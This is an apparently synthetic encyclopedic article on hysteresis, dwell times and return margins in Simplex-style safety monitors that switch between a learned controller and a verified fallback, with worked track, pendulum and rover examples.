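# Switching hysteresis in safety monitors for learned controllers

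## Two controllers, one switch, and how rapid alternation arises

Switching hysteresis is a design rule for machines with two controllers and a switching monitor that decides at each time step which one acts. The learned controller, today often a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback controller is simpler and usually slower, and its designers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in certain states. A monitor with hysteresis switches to the fallback controller under one condition and back to the learned controller only under a stricter one.

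A household thermostat does the same with heat. It might turn the heating on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when the room reaches 21 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which it was a moment ago. Hysteresis is this dependence on the current mode as well as on the measurement. With a single threshold at 20 °C, every small fluctuation around it would switch the heating on or off, and control engineers call this rapid switching chattering.

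Research on safety monitors has long focused on when to take control away from the learned controller, with less attention to how to give it back. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots, criticized existing techniques for lacking a principled and safe way to return control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, observed that in the traditional design the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over.

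### The Simplex architecture

That traditional design is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which was not developed for machine learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) were concerned with factories where people no longer dared to change the control software. In one anecdote, the last attempt to modify a plant's code had stopped the whole process, and the line manager did not want another. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, which does not work for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the vote discards the improvement. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

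Simplex keeps the old, trusted controller on standby while the new one runs, and judges the new one by whether the plant stays within its safety limits rather than by whether its outputs match the old one's. The Simplex team demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum (a pole hinged at its base), inviting the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and even to introduce bugs. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

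The design changes little when a neural network replaces the untested upgrade. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe the same three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides between them. They built it for a real pendulum and a small rover. In the pendulum, the monitor's rule depends only on the state of the pole and what the safe controller can do from that state, so the rule is the same whether the network is good, bad or under attack. This is the design's main attraction, because the proof has to cover only the monitor and the safe controller, which are small, and not the large, opaque network.

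### Where the fallback can still help

A fallback controller can keep a system safe only from certain states, which form the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues give the example of a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Its recoverable region consists of the states in which this braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

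With a = 4 m/s², a rover moving at 2 m/s needs half a metre to stop, and one moving at 4 m/s needs two metres. One metre from a wall, the first is recoverable and the second is not, although neither has hit anything yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more drastic example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken any rule yet, but stopping from that speed takes about 125 metres even with hard braking at 8 m/s², so a crash is certain.

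By definition, the recoverable region contains no unsafe state, and from any state in it, one time step under the fallback ends in the region again. The system therefore remains safe for as long as the fallback stays in charge. The true region is rarely known exactly, so engineers work with an approximation that lies inside it. For their pendulum, Nesti and colleagues fit an ellipsoid around the upright position, and they regard it as a coarse underestimate.

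Because the system has inertia, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable region rather than at the edge of the unsafe one. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples to a popular rule, which is to switch when the monitor predicts a violation within a fixed time. Under this rule, the fallback may take over too late to avoid the violation. Switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe, but the paper also shows that it sometimes excludes the learned controller from situations in which that controller would have done no harm.

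### The forward switch

The forward-switch condition triggers the forward switch, which is the change from the learned controller to the fallback. The monitor decides once per control period, which lasts one time step, and the machine holds a single command until the next decision. The monitor therefore has to look at least one period ahead, because a command could take the machine out of the recoverable region before the next check, and the fallback may then be unable to recover it.

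Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the test. The one that needs the least computation is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one control period, and to switch whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region. This method ignores the command that the learned controller proposes, so it tends to switch early. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to the operating limits of a small local power network, moving each limit inwards by the control period times the fastest rate at which the variable can approach it.

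A second way is for the monitor to simulate one step of the proposed command on a model of the machine and check whether the predicted state is still recoverable. This works if the model is deterministic and accurate. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues compare the predicted state of a delivery robot on a pavement with regions computed beforehand. Their decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 in the worst case, under a tenth of the control period.

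When the next state is uncertain, the monitor can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the machine could reach. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, requires every state the machine can reach during the period to be safe, and every state it can reach at the end of the period to be recoverable. The monitor has to finish the computation within the period, which is difficult for machines with many state variables.

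Yang and colleagues prove by induction that this test keeps the machine safe. The machine starts in a recoverable state. If the test passes, the state at the monitor's next check is also recoverable. If the test fails, the fallback takes over immediately from the current state, which is still recoverable. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee needs the one-step prediction, but they leave it out of their pendulum monitor for lack of computing time. They rely instead on the margin in their underestimated region, and report that the case they were worried about never occurred in their experiments.

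### Why the opposite of the forward condition is a poor way back

The reverse switch returns control from the fallback to the learned controller when the reverse-switch condition permits it. Phan and colleagues require that this condition never hold in a state where the forward condition would fire. The most permissive rule that meets this requirement returns control to the learned controller as soon as the forward condition stops holding. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor of this kind unlatched. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met.

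The plain opposite holds as soon as the fallback moves the state just inside the boundary. The learned controller then resumes in nearly the same state as when it was switched out, so it will probably issue nearly the same command and bring the machine back to the boundary one step later.

A small example shows the pattern. A machine moves along a straight track, and only its distance from the boundary of the recoverable region matters. In each step, the learned controller moves it 8 cm towards the boundary, while the fallback moves it 5 cm away. The monitor blocks any learned step that would cross the boundary. Landing exactly on the boundary still counts as recoverable, so the forward-switch condition holds whenever the distance is below 8 cm. The machine starts at 10 cm with the learned controller in charge.

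The first learned step ends at 2 cm. Another would cross, so the monitor switches forward to the fallback. One fallback step brings the machine to 7 cm, which is still too close, and a second brings it to 12 cm. The forward condition no longer holds, so the monitor switches back to the learned controller, whose next step ends at 4 cm. The monitor switches forward again, one fallback step brings the machine to 9 cm, and the monitor switches back. The alternation continues until the machine returns to 10 cm after 13 steps and 10 switches, five in each direction, and the learned controller never takes two steps in a row.

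The forward condition stays the same, but the learned controller now regains control only once the distance has reached 40 cm, which is five learned steps. This extra distance is the reverse-switch margin. The table shows the distance at the start of each step and the controller that acts during it.

| Step | One threshold: distance (cm) | Controller | Return at 40 cm: distance (cm) | Controller |
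|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | learned | 10 | learned |
| 2 | 2 | fallback | 2 | fallback |
| 3 | 7 | fallback | 7 | fallback |
| 4 | 12 | learned | 12 | fallback |
| 5 | 4 | fallback | 17 | fallback |
| 6 | 9 | learned | 22 | fallback |
| 7 | 1 | fallback | 27 | fallback |
| 8 | 6 | fallback | 32 | fallback |
| 9 | 11 | learned | 37 | fallback |
| 10 | 3 | fallback | 42 | learned |
| 11 | 8 | learned | 34 | learned |
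| 12 | 0 | fallback | 26 | learned |
| 13 | 5 | fallback | 18 | learned |
| Next | 10 | learned | 10 | learned |

The margin reduces the number of switches in 13 steps from 10 to 2. The machine never crosses the boundary under either rule, and the learned controller acts in 5 of the 13 steps under both. Its share stays the same because, in a cycle that ends where it began, the learned controller's 8 cm steps must balance the other controller's 5 cm steps. That takes five learned steps for every eight of the other controller's, wherever the return threshold lies. The margin groups the learned steps into one run and keeps the machine further from the boundary, at an average of 22 cm instead of 6 cm.

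The margin lengthens the cycle but does not end it, because a controller that always heads for the boundary still gets there, after five steps instead of one. Returning at 80 cm would stretch the cycle to 26 steps, still with two switches in each. To break the cycle, the learned controller's behaviour has to change. Phan and colleagues try to change it by retraining the network while the fallback is in charge, with a penalty for commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The fallback may also happen to carry the machine to a place from which the learned controller does not head for the boundary. The example assumes this never happens, but a real controller that settles well inside the region would be in charge for more than 5 of every 13 steps.

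### The band between the thresholds

Between 8 and 40 cm neither condition holds, and whichever controller is in charge stays in charge. Damare and colleagues write the switching logic as three cases. If the learned controller is in charge and the forward-switch condition holds, the fallback takes over. If the fallback is in charge and the reverse-switch condition holds, the learned controller takes over. Otherwise nothing changes. The monitor therefore has to store only which controller is in charge, and it would not need to store even that if the reverse-switch condition were simply the opposite of the forward-switch condition.

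Such bands are common in ordinary control. Yang and colleagues use a water tank as a test case. The pump may stop only when the level is 7 or higher, and its restart sequence may begin only when the level is below 5. At a level of 6, the pump stays in whichever state it is already in, running or stopped.

Nesti and colleagues use a wide band for their pendulum. Their ellipsoid gives every state a safety value, which one can scale to be 1 at the upright position and 0 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The learned controller loses control when the value falls to 0 and regains it only above 0.9. Because the value falls with the square of the distance from the centre, the state must first return to within about a third of the way from the centre to the edge. They chose 0.9 by experiment, expressly to prevent frequent switches. Desai and colleagues likewise have their drone return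 to an inner region, which they call "safer", before the learned controller may fly it again.

### Noise, rounding and disturbances

In the track example, the two controllers produce the alternation by themselves, even with perfect sensors and exact arithmetic. Sensor noise can also cause chattering when neither controller is pushing much. If the machine stands still at 8 cm and the distance sensor errs by a centimetre either way, a single threshold flips the decision at random from one step to the next. A margin completely prevents this kind of chattering once the band is wider than the spread of the readings, because noise alone cannot then move the measured distance across it.

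Numerical error has the same effect. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) analyses a design that, in theory, does not chatter when the disturbance is either absent or worst-case. When the state reaches the switching surface, the safe control law steers it along the surface rather than back across it. In simulation, however, rounding errors push the state from one side to the other, and both the mode and the command are likely to chatter. A disturbance that pushes the state alternately inwards and outwards is worse, because it can make the monitor switch as fast as the disturbance changes direction.

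Industrial experience is good evidence that switching between controllers need not cause chattering. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) notes that noisy measurements can cause chattering in schemes that switch between ordinary feedback controllers, but it also cites more than 60 years of industrial use in which well-designed schemes switched smoothly. Such schemes usually need neither a dead band (a gap between thresholds) nor a dwell time (a minimum time between switches), provided that the idle controller does not keep accumulating error. However, they typically pass on the larger or the smaller of two commands, so they switch when the two are equal and the command does not jump. When a neural network commands full speed and a fallback commands full brake, the two commands are not equal at the switch, so the industrial experience is much less informative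 about controllers that pull in opposite directions.

### What chattering does to a machine

The first problem with rapid alternation is jerky commands. Jäger and colleagues write that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a safety constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the control action non-smooth, degrades performance and wears out the actuators, the motors and valves that carry out the commands. They are discussing safety filters, which correct a command instead of replacing the controller, and they take the point from earlier work. Hobbs and colleagues, who discuss monitors that choose between two controllers, also mention wear. They add that on-board components may be interrupted and that passengers may find the interventions abrupt, as in a car whose safety system can only brake at full force. They use "chatter" for any jump in the command, including a single hard switch.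 Both papers offer these points as engineering judgement and give no figure for wear per switch.

The number of switches per second depends on the control period. Ten switches in 13 steps would be about eight per second on Nesti and colleagues' rover, which runs at 100 milliseconds per step, and more than 190 per second on their pendulum, which runs at 4 milliseconds per step.

Each switch can also disturb the machine for a while afterwards. Sha and colleagues warned that a software unit that comes online without information about the current state may show "undesirable transients". In their upgrade procedure, the new unit therefore runs with its output unused until that output settles, and then takes over. Upgrades are rare, but under chattering a controller with internal memory goes through a changeover every few steps, and the transient from one switch may still be under way when the next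 one comes.

Hobbs and colleagues advise that a safety system should not activate often, because every activation interrupts the primary mission. The machine on the track is an extreme case. Under the single threshold, it never gets further than 12 cm from the boundary and ends each cycle where it started, however long it runs. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer does not handle the switching properly.

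## Keep the fallback in charge, for good or for a fixed time

The surest way to stop two controllers from alternating is never to switch back, and the next surest is to wait a fixed time before doing so. Neither rule depends on how far the machine is from the boundary of the recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a latched monitor may keep the fallback in charge for a fixed time, or until a human operator has assessed the problem and hands control back. Some systems also need a human-supervised computer reset before the learned controller may act again.

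### The case for a permanent latch

A permanent latch suited the original purpose of Simplex, which was to try out new control software on a running plant. If a new version drove the plant outside its safety limits, it had a bug that would remain until someone fixed it. Sha and colleagues describe a group of three computers, where a leader controls the plant while the others monitor it. If most of the monitoring computers find that the leader has broken the safety rules, they "impeach" it within two of the group's longest sampling periods, and one of them takes over. If the leader's computer fails, the group continues with two. If the changeover to a new version fails, the system can return to the old version and abort the upgrade. Anyone who wants to try again must start a new upgrade, presumably after fixing the bug.

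The same reasoning applies to a neural network with fixed weights, which computes the same command whenever it receives the same inputs. If it has steered toward a wall once, it will do so again in the same situation, however long the fallback has been in charge. Phan and colleagues count the lack of any way to correct the controller as a limitation of the traditional design, and write that reverse switching makes sense only if the controller is corrected. They therefore retrain the network before they let it act again.

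A latch has practical advantages too. Chattering is impossible, because the monitor can switch only once between visits from the operator. Engineers have no margin or waiting time to tune. The operator can look for causes that the monitor does not measure, such as a dirty camera lens or an intruder in the network.

This reasoning is more convincing for an upgrade test, where a forward switch is good evidence of a bug, than for a learned controller, where it often is not. A good learned controller can trigger forward switches by working close to the boundary, or because a gust of wind has pushed the machine there. Under a permanent latch, each of these events leaves the fallback in charge for good, just as a breakdown would.

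### The mission under a latch

The main objection to a permanent latch is that the fallback then has to finish the mission. The rover from the earlier example, whose fallback brakes as hard as it can, would stop in front of the first obstacle that triggers a forward switch and stay there, safe but unable to reach its target.

The designers could build a fallback that also steers around obstacles and finds the target, but it would be more complicated and harder to prove safe. A permanent latch therefore tends to enlarge the part of the system that needs proof. Phan and colleagues make the converse point that with a well-designed reverse switch, the fallback doesn't have to provide performance, so it can be simpler and designed mainly for safety.

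Manual re-enabling avoids this problem only if a person can reach the machine. Process plants commonly use this kind of latch, which keeps a tripped plant in its safe state until somebody resets it. In a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis, Ed Marszal describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and discusses when an automatic reset is less hazardous.

Combat aircraft use a much shorter latch. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, described by Hobbs and colleagues, takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The designers required it to release control as soon as the aircraft would clear the terrain, and to let the pilot interrupt it at any time. They ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to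 turn the system off. Where people can disable a monitor, holding on to control for too long may reduce safety as well as performance.

The same system shows a weakness of a short latch. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain, even if the pilot is still unconscious, and has to step in again if the aircraft goes into another dive. An operator who assessed the problem before returning control would notice that the pilot was unconscious.

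### Why fast alternation can be unstable

The second view is that the fallback should keep control for a minimum time, called the dwell time, and then give it back. The argument comes from the theory of switched systems, which studies machines that change between several control laws. Its best-known result is that two controllers that each keep a machine stable on their own can make it unstable when they alternate quickly.

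In a small example, a machine has two errors, x and y, which should both be zero. In each step, whichever controller is in charge halves both errors. Controller A also adds the old y to x, so x becomes x/2 + y, and controller B adds the old x to y, so y becomes y/2 + x. Both errors start at 16. The table shows the larger of the two.

| Step | A alone | A and B alternate every step | A and B alternate every three steps |
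|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 34 | 14 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 60 | 11 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 105 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 185 | 6.4 |

Controller A and its mirror image, B, are each stable alone. When they alternate every step, the errors grow by about 46% every two steps. When they alternate every two steps, the errors still grow by about 12% every four steps. When they alternate every three steps, the errors shrink by about 41% every six steps.

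This happens because each controller increases one error before reducing it. Under A, x rises from 16 to 24 in the first step and then starts to fall. If B takes over after that step, it adds the enlarged x to y, and when A returns, it adds the enlarged y to x. With fast alternation, the temporary increases from both controllers add up, because the monitor keeps switching away before the decreases that would have followed.

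Morse (1995) states in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* that if the order in which the control laws act makes a difference, stability cannot in general be assured unless the dwell time is long enough. The order matters here, since A followed by B turns the errors (16, 16) into (12, 28), while B followed by A turns them into (28, 12).

### Dwell time and average dwell time

Morse also shows how to calculate a sufficient dwell time. Suppose that a stay of length s under one controller multiplies the overall error by at most e^(a − λs), where a measures how large the temporary increase can be and λ is the rate at which the error decays afterwards. Once s exceeds a/λ, this factor is below one, so the stay reduces the error. If every stay lasts longer than the largest a/λ among the controllers, the error decays to zero. In the example, with the overall error measured as √(x² + y²), the worst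 factor for a single stay is 1.21 after one step, 1.06 after two and 0.77 after three. Three steps are therefore enough, which agrees with the table.

A fixed dwell time is stricter than stability requires, because one short stay does little harm if longer ones make up for it. The average dwell time relaxes the rule accordingly. Let N(t) be the number of switches in any period of length t. The switching has average dwell time τ if, for every such period,

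N(t) ≤ N₀ + t/τ,

where N₀ is a fixed allowance for bursts. With N₀ = 3 and τ = 10 seconds, the machine may switch three times within one second, but no more than nine times in a minute. With N₀ = 1, the bound amounts to an ordinary dwell time, because two switches can then never be less than τ apart.

The same a and λ show why an average is enough. N switches divide a period of length t into N + 1 stays, so the error at the end is at most e^(a(N + 1) − λt) times the error at the start. Inserting the bound on N gives

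e^(a(N₀ + 1)) · e^(−(λ − a/τ)t).

The first factor is constant, and the second falls to zero when τ is greater than a/λ, which is the same threshold as before. A larger burst allowance raises the worst temporary error but does not change whether the error dies out.

A safety monitor can apply such a bound only to the reverse switch, because refusing a forward switch would be dangerous. The monitor could keep a budget of N₀ switches, restore one every τ, and permit a return only when at least two remain, one for the return and one for the forward switch that may follow it.

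Some designers also want a dwell time to prevent Zeno behaviour, in which the controllers switch infinitely often in a finite time. This can happen in a continuous-time model with a single threshold, and the equations of motion may then have no ordinary solution. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) excludes it in a speed controller for self-driving cars by requiring a minimum time between any two switches. The minimum applies to switches between the learned controller and the fallback, and to the fallback's switches between stored and newly learned vehicle models.

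A real monitor cannot show Zeno behaviour, because it switches at most once per control period. Morse remarks that, for this reason, computing time reduces the need for hysteresis to some extent. But switching every period is still chattering, so the limit on computing speed solves only the mathematical problem of Zeno behaviour.

### A return rule with a timer

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) turns the dwell time into a complete rule for returning control to the learned controller. The robot in the paper delivers parcels along a pavement two metres wide, so it must stay within one metre of its planned path. Its learned controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions. The fallback steers towards a point on the path one metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

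Under this rule, the learned controller acts if two conditions hold, and otherwise the fallback does. First, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's command would take the robot in one control period, and this predicted state must lie in the safe operating region, from which the fallback can return the robot to the path without breaking the one-metre limit. Second, a time T_d must have passed since the forward switch.

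While the learned controller is in charge, the timer has already run out, so the first condition alone determines when the monitor makes the forward switch. After a forward switch, the monitor applies the same test with the same threshold but adds the wait. The rule therefore has only one spatial threshold, and its hysteresis comes entirely from the timer.

To find T_d, the team simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states, which varied in distance from the path, heading and position along it. They tried each state on 100 random paths, or 1,190,700 runs of 15 seconds. A run counted as successful once the robot had stayed within 0.1 m of the path for at least 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery from a starting state in the operating region took 12.45 seconds, so the team set T_d to that time. That is 249 control periods, during which the robot covers about six metres at the fallback's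 top speed.

With this timer, the robot can switch about ten times a minute at most, whereas a single threshold without a timer would allow up to 20 switches a second. However, the timer keeps the fallback in charge for as long as the slowest recovery in more than a million runs, even when the robot is back on its path after two seconds. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a long time. They suggest an average dwell time as a remedy, but expect it to need stricter monitoring of the return.

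The 12.45 seconds are also a worst case only among the simulated situations. On a course with sharp turns, the robot later strayed further from its path than in any simulated run that started in the operating region, so some recoveries may take longer than T_d.

The dwell-time theory only partly covers this robot. It assumes that each controller is stable on its own, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the learned controller has no such guarantee and may even destabilise the system. If one of the two controllers is unstable, staying under it longer makes things worse, and no dwell time imposed on both can make the theorem apply.

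A weaker argument still works. If T_d is long enough, every stay under the fallback ends with the robot close to its path, whatever the learned controller did before. Errors then cannot build up from one cycle to the next as they did between A and B. This argument requires a long stay only under the fallback, which is the only place the rule imposes one. The monitor can still switch away from the learned controller after a single step.

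Mao and colleagues require the learned controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, which is harder to justify on safety grounds. Taken literally, this rule would delay a switch to the fallback that became necessary soon after the learned controller regained control. The delay is harmless only if the learned controller cannot drive the system to the boundary of the recoverable region within the minimum time, and a monitor can ensure that only by returning control when the system is far enough inside the region.

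### Several clear checks in a row

A monitor can also return control only after the forward-switch condition has failed to hold for k checks in a row, with a single alarm resetting the count to zero. The convergence test in the robot simulations has this form, since it requires the robot to stay within 0.1 m of the path for 1.5 seconds, or 30 consecutive simulation steps. Jäger and colleagues use the test beforehand to calculate T_d. A monitor could instead run it on the robot and return control as soon as the robot passes, which in most recoveries would be much earlier than 12.45 seconds.

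Requiring several clear readings in a row works well against random noise. Suppose a machine is exactly at the threshold, and each noisy reading is clear with probability one half, independently of the others. A monitor that needs one clear reading returns control after two checks on average. If it needs ten in a row, the average rises to 2,046 checks, which is more than three minutes at 100 milliseconds per check. If it needs thirty in a row, the average wait is more than three years, even at 50 milliseconds per check.

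These figures depend heavily on the readings being independent, but errors in real sensors often last longer than one reading. If glare makes a wall look further away than it really is, and this lasts for two seconds, all thirty checks pass and the monitor returns control to the learned controller too close to the wall.

Counting clear checks also takes the machine further from the boundary only if the fallback keeps moving it away. On the straight track described earlier, the fallback gains 5 cm per step, and the first clear check comes at 12 cm. A monitor that waits for three clear checks returns control at 22 cm, so the count acts as a margin. If the fallback instead stopped the machine at 12 cm, the count would still finish, and the learned controller would resume where it could take only one step before losing control again.

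### Time compared with distance

On that track, a timer and a distance threshold can give the same result. The fallback needs eight steps to take the machine from 2 cm to 42 cm, so a wait of eight steps and a return threshold of 40 cm hand back control at the same moment. They differ once the fallback's speed changes. If a headwind slows it to half a centimetre per step, the machine is only at 6 cm when the timer expires, and the learned controller's next step of 8 cm would cross the boundary. If a tailwind raises the fallback's speed to 10 cm per step, the machine reaches 42 cm after four steps, but the timer keeps the fallback in charge for four more unnecessary steps.

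A designer can guard against the first error by setting the timer for the worst case, as with the 12.45 seconds, but this makes the second error more common. It is better to check the state as well when the timer expires, so that the timer sets only a minimum stay. Jäger and colleagues do this with their first condition. Morse describes a similar combination for supervisors that choose among many controllers for a plant whose properties are partly unknown. When the dwell time ends, the supervisor compares the controllers on recent data and switches only if another one seems likely to do better. Otherwise it keeps the current controller and repeats the comparison at short intervals.

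One advantage of a timer over a distance threshold is that it always expires. The braking rover may stop half a metre from a wall. If the return rule requires a distance of one metre, the rover will never meet it, because its fallback can only brake, so the rule accidentally becomes a permanent latch. With a timer and a check of the proposed command, the learned controller can take over after a few seconds and back away from the wall.

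The best argument for the latch was that neither elapsed time nor distance shows whether the learned controller will repeat its mistake. The record of past switches provides some evidence, and a waiting rule can use it. Morse notes that supervisors which try out controllers in a fixed order usually have a dwell time that grows with the number of switches. In a safety monitor, the wait could start at one second and double after each forward switch, so that the tenth wait would last 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes. A controller with a persistent fault would soon be out of use almost permanently, while one switched out because of a single gust of wind would return after a second. The monitor would also have to shorten the wait after a long period without trouble, since otherwise occasional switches would eventually keep even a good controller out of use.

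## Return control after a margin of several time steps

A monitor can combine distance and time by keeping the fallback in control until the machine is far enough inside the forward-switch boundary that the learned controller can act for several steps before the next forward switch. The designer chooses the number of steps, say five, and the machine's speed determines the distance, because a fast machine covers more distance in five steps than a slow one.

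In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, Johnson, Bak and colleagues (2016) wanted a monitor that keeps the system safe while using the learned controller as much as possible. Their monitor computes reachable states while the machine is running, which more than doubled the region in which they could verify the fallback for an inverted pendulum. According to Phan and colleagues, Johnson's group also noted that control should return only when the forward-switch condition is false, and that preventing frequent switching might take a stricter condition, though the group did not pursue this idea.

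### Simulating the learned controller before it returns

Phan and colleagues turned the remark into two rules. Under the first, the monitor tries out the learned controller on a model of the machine while the fallback is still in charge. It starts from the current state, computes the command that the network would issue, moves the model forward by one step, computes the next command, and continues for T steps. Control returns only if the forward-switch condition fails to hold in every state along the way:

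FSC(s_k, π(s_k)) is false for k = 0, 1, …, T, where s_(k+1) = f(s_k, π(s_k)).

Here s₀ is the current state, π(s) is the network's command in state s, f is the model, and FSC is the forward-switch condition. The test covers T + 1 commands, starting with the one the network would issue immediately. If the model is exact, the learned controller therefore keeps control for at least T + 1 steps.

On the straight track described earlier, T = 4 gives the same return threshold of 40 cm, because the learned controller there always heads for the boundary. A learned controller that headed away from the boundary would pass the test at any distance and regain control immediately. The rule's main advantage is that it delays the return only when the learned controller is about to cross the boundary.

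The team used T = 10 for a simulated pendulum and for a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A simple distance from the unsafe region is a poor measure of danger for the pancreas, because its fallback can only switch the insulin pump off, and insulin already under the skin keeps lowering blood glucose. A glucose level of 6 mmol/L may be harmless with little insulin under the skin and dangerous with a lot. The forward-switch condition therefore runs the model with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again, and checks that glucose never falls below 4 mmol/L. The return rule repeats that check at each of its 11 states, so it runs one simulation inside another.

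For the pendulum, Phan and colleagues describe the test as ten simulated steps without a safety violation. Taken literally, this is weaker than the general formula. A pendulum can leave the recoverable region some time before it breaks a limit, so ten steps without a violation could still include a forward switch. The general formula is better to copy because it tests the forward-switch condition itself.

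The simulation uses the network's current weights, which change while the fallback is in control because the team retrains the network during that time. A state that fails the test may therefore pass it a few steps later. Retraining stops when the network regains control, so the network that acts is the one the monitor just tested. The team adds random noise to the network's commands to get more varied training samples, but never to the commands that the machine carries out, so the noise does not make the prediction less accurate.

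Without retraining, the rule can leave the fallback in control permanently. The pendulum's fallback brings the pole upright and the cart to the centre of its track, then holds them there. If a network with fixed weights would trigger a forward switch within ten steps from that position, it will fail the test at every step from then on. Keeping such a network out of use may be the right decision, but the designer should know that the rule can have this effect.

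### Keeping a distance from the boundary

The second rule needs no simulation of the network. The monitor returns control when the state is more than a distance ε from every state in which the forward-switch condition would hold:

inf { d(s, s′) : FSC(s′, π(s′)) holds } > ε.

The infimum is the distance to the nearest such state. Phan and colleagues instead write a supremum, which is the distance to the furthest one, and repeat it in the conference version. A supremum would make the rule useless, because a rover about to touch one obstacle would qualify for a return as long as another obstacle was far enough away. The accompanying text requires a state "sufficiently far" from the switching boundary, and a drawing shows the return region nested inside that boundary, so they clearly meant the infimum.

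A designer can convert a distance into time steps by knowing the most the state can move in one step, L. If ε = m·L, then after k steps the state is still more than (m − k)·L from the nearest forward switch, so the forward-switch condition cannot hold for the next m steps.

The distance d is hard to choose when the state mixes different quantities. A pendulum's state includes the cart's position in metres and the pole's angle in radians. The recoverable region that Phan and colleagues computed extends 0.97 metres from the centre in position but only 0.17 radians, or about 10 degrees, in angle. A margin of 0.2 in these raw units would be modest for the cart but impossible for the pole, because it exceeds the pole's limit. The designer has to rescale the variables first, and the choice of scale then matters as much as the choice of ε. Phan and colleagues used simulation for the pendulum, which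 avoids this problem, and distance for a rover, where the important quantity is already a length.

### The rover's return distance

The rover is a disk with a radius of 10 cm that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors with a range of 2 metres, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum braking rate of 1.6 m/s², and its control period is 0.1 seconds. It must always be able to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. The designers allow another centimetre because an obstacle can stick out slightly between two sensors.

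The monitor simulates one step of the proposed command and makes the forward switch if the smallest sensor reading would then be below

d_safe + v²/(2·a_max) + ε = 0.2 + v²/3.2 + 0.01 metres.

In this formula, ε is the one-centimetre allowance for blind spots. Phan and colleagues also use ε for a different quantity, the margin in the general distance rule. The threshold is 0.21 metres when the rover is stationary and 0.41 metres at full speed, when it needs 0.2 metres to brake.

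The reverse-switch condition requires the smallest reading to be at least

m·v_max·dt + d_safe + d_brake + ε = 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres,

where dt is the control period, d_brake is the braking distance from full speed, and m is 5. The first term is the reverse-switch margin. It is the distance that the rover covers in five steps at full speed, and the other three terms add up to the highest forward-switch threshold.

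To see what the margin guarantees, suppose the learned controller drives straight at an obstacle at full speed as soon as it regains control. If the smallest reading falls by no more than the distance travelled, it falls by at most 8 cm per step. The forward check always looks one step ahead, so it compares the reading in the third column with 0.41 metres.

| Steps since the return | Lowest possible reading (m) | Lowest possible reading one step later (m) | Can a forward switch occur? |
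|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | no |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | no |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | no |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 | no |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.41 | no |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.33 | yes |

A forward switch is impossible at the moment of return and at the next m − 1 = 4 checks. The learned controller therefore acts for at least five steps, or half a second, even if it takes the worst possible actions. The argument depends only on the rover's top speed and braking rate, not on the network.

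When the rover is moving slowly, the rule is stricter than this guarantee requires. From a standstill, the rover needs the full half second to reach top speed and covers only 0.2 metres in that time. A monitor that accounted for the current speed could return control at 0.61 metres and still guarantee five steps. Phan and colleagues assume full speed throughout, which reduces the test to a single comparison.

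The sensors' range limits how large m can be. With m = 20, the return distance would be 2.01 metres, but a sensor that detects nothing reports its maximum range of 2 metres. The condition could never hold, even in an empty field, and the fallback would keep control permanently.

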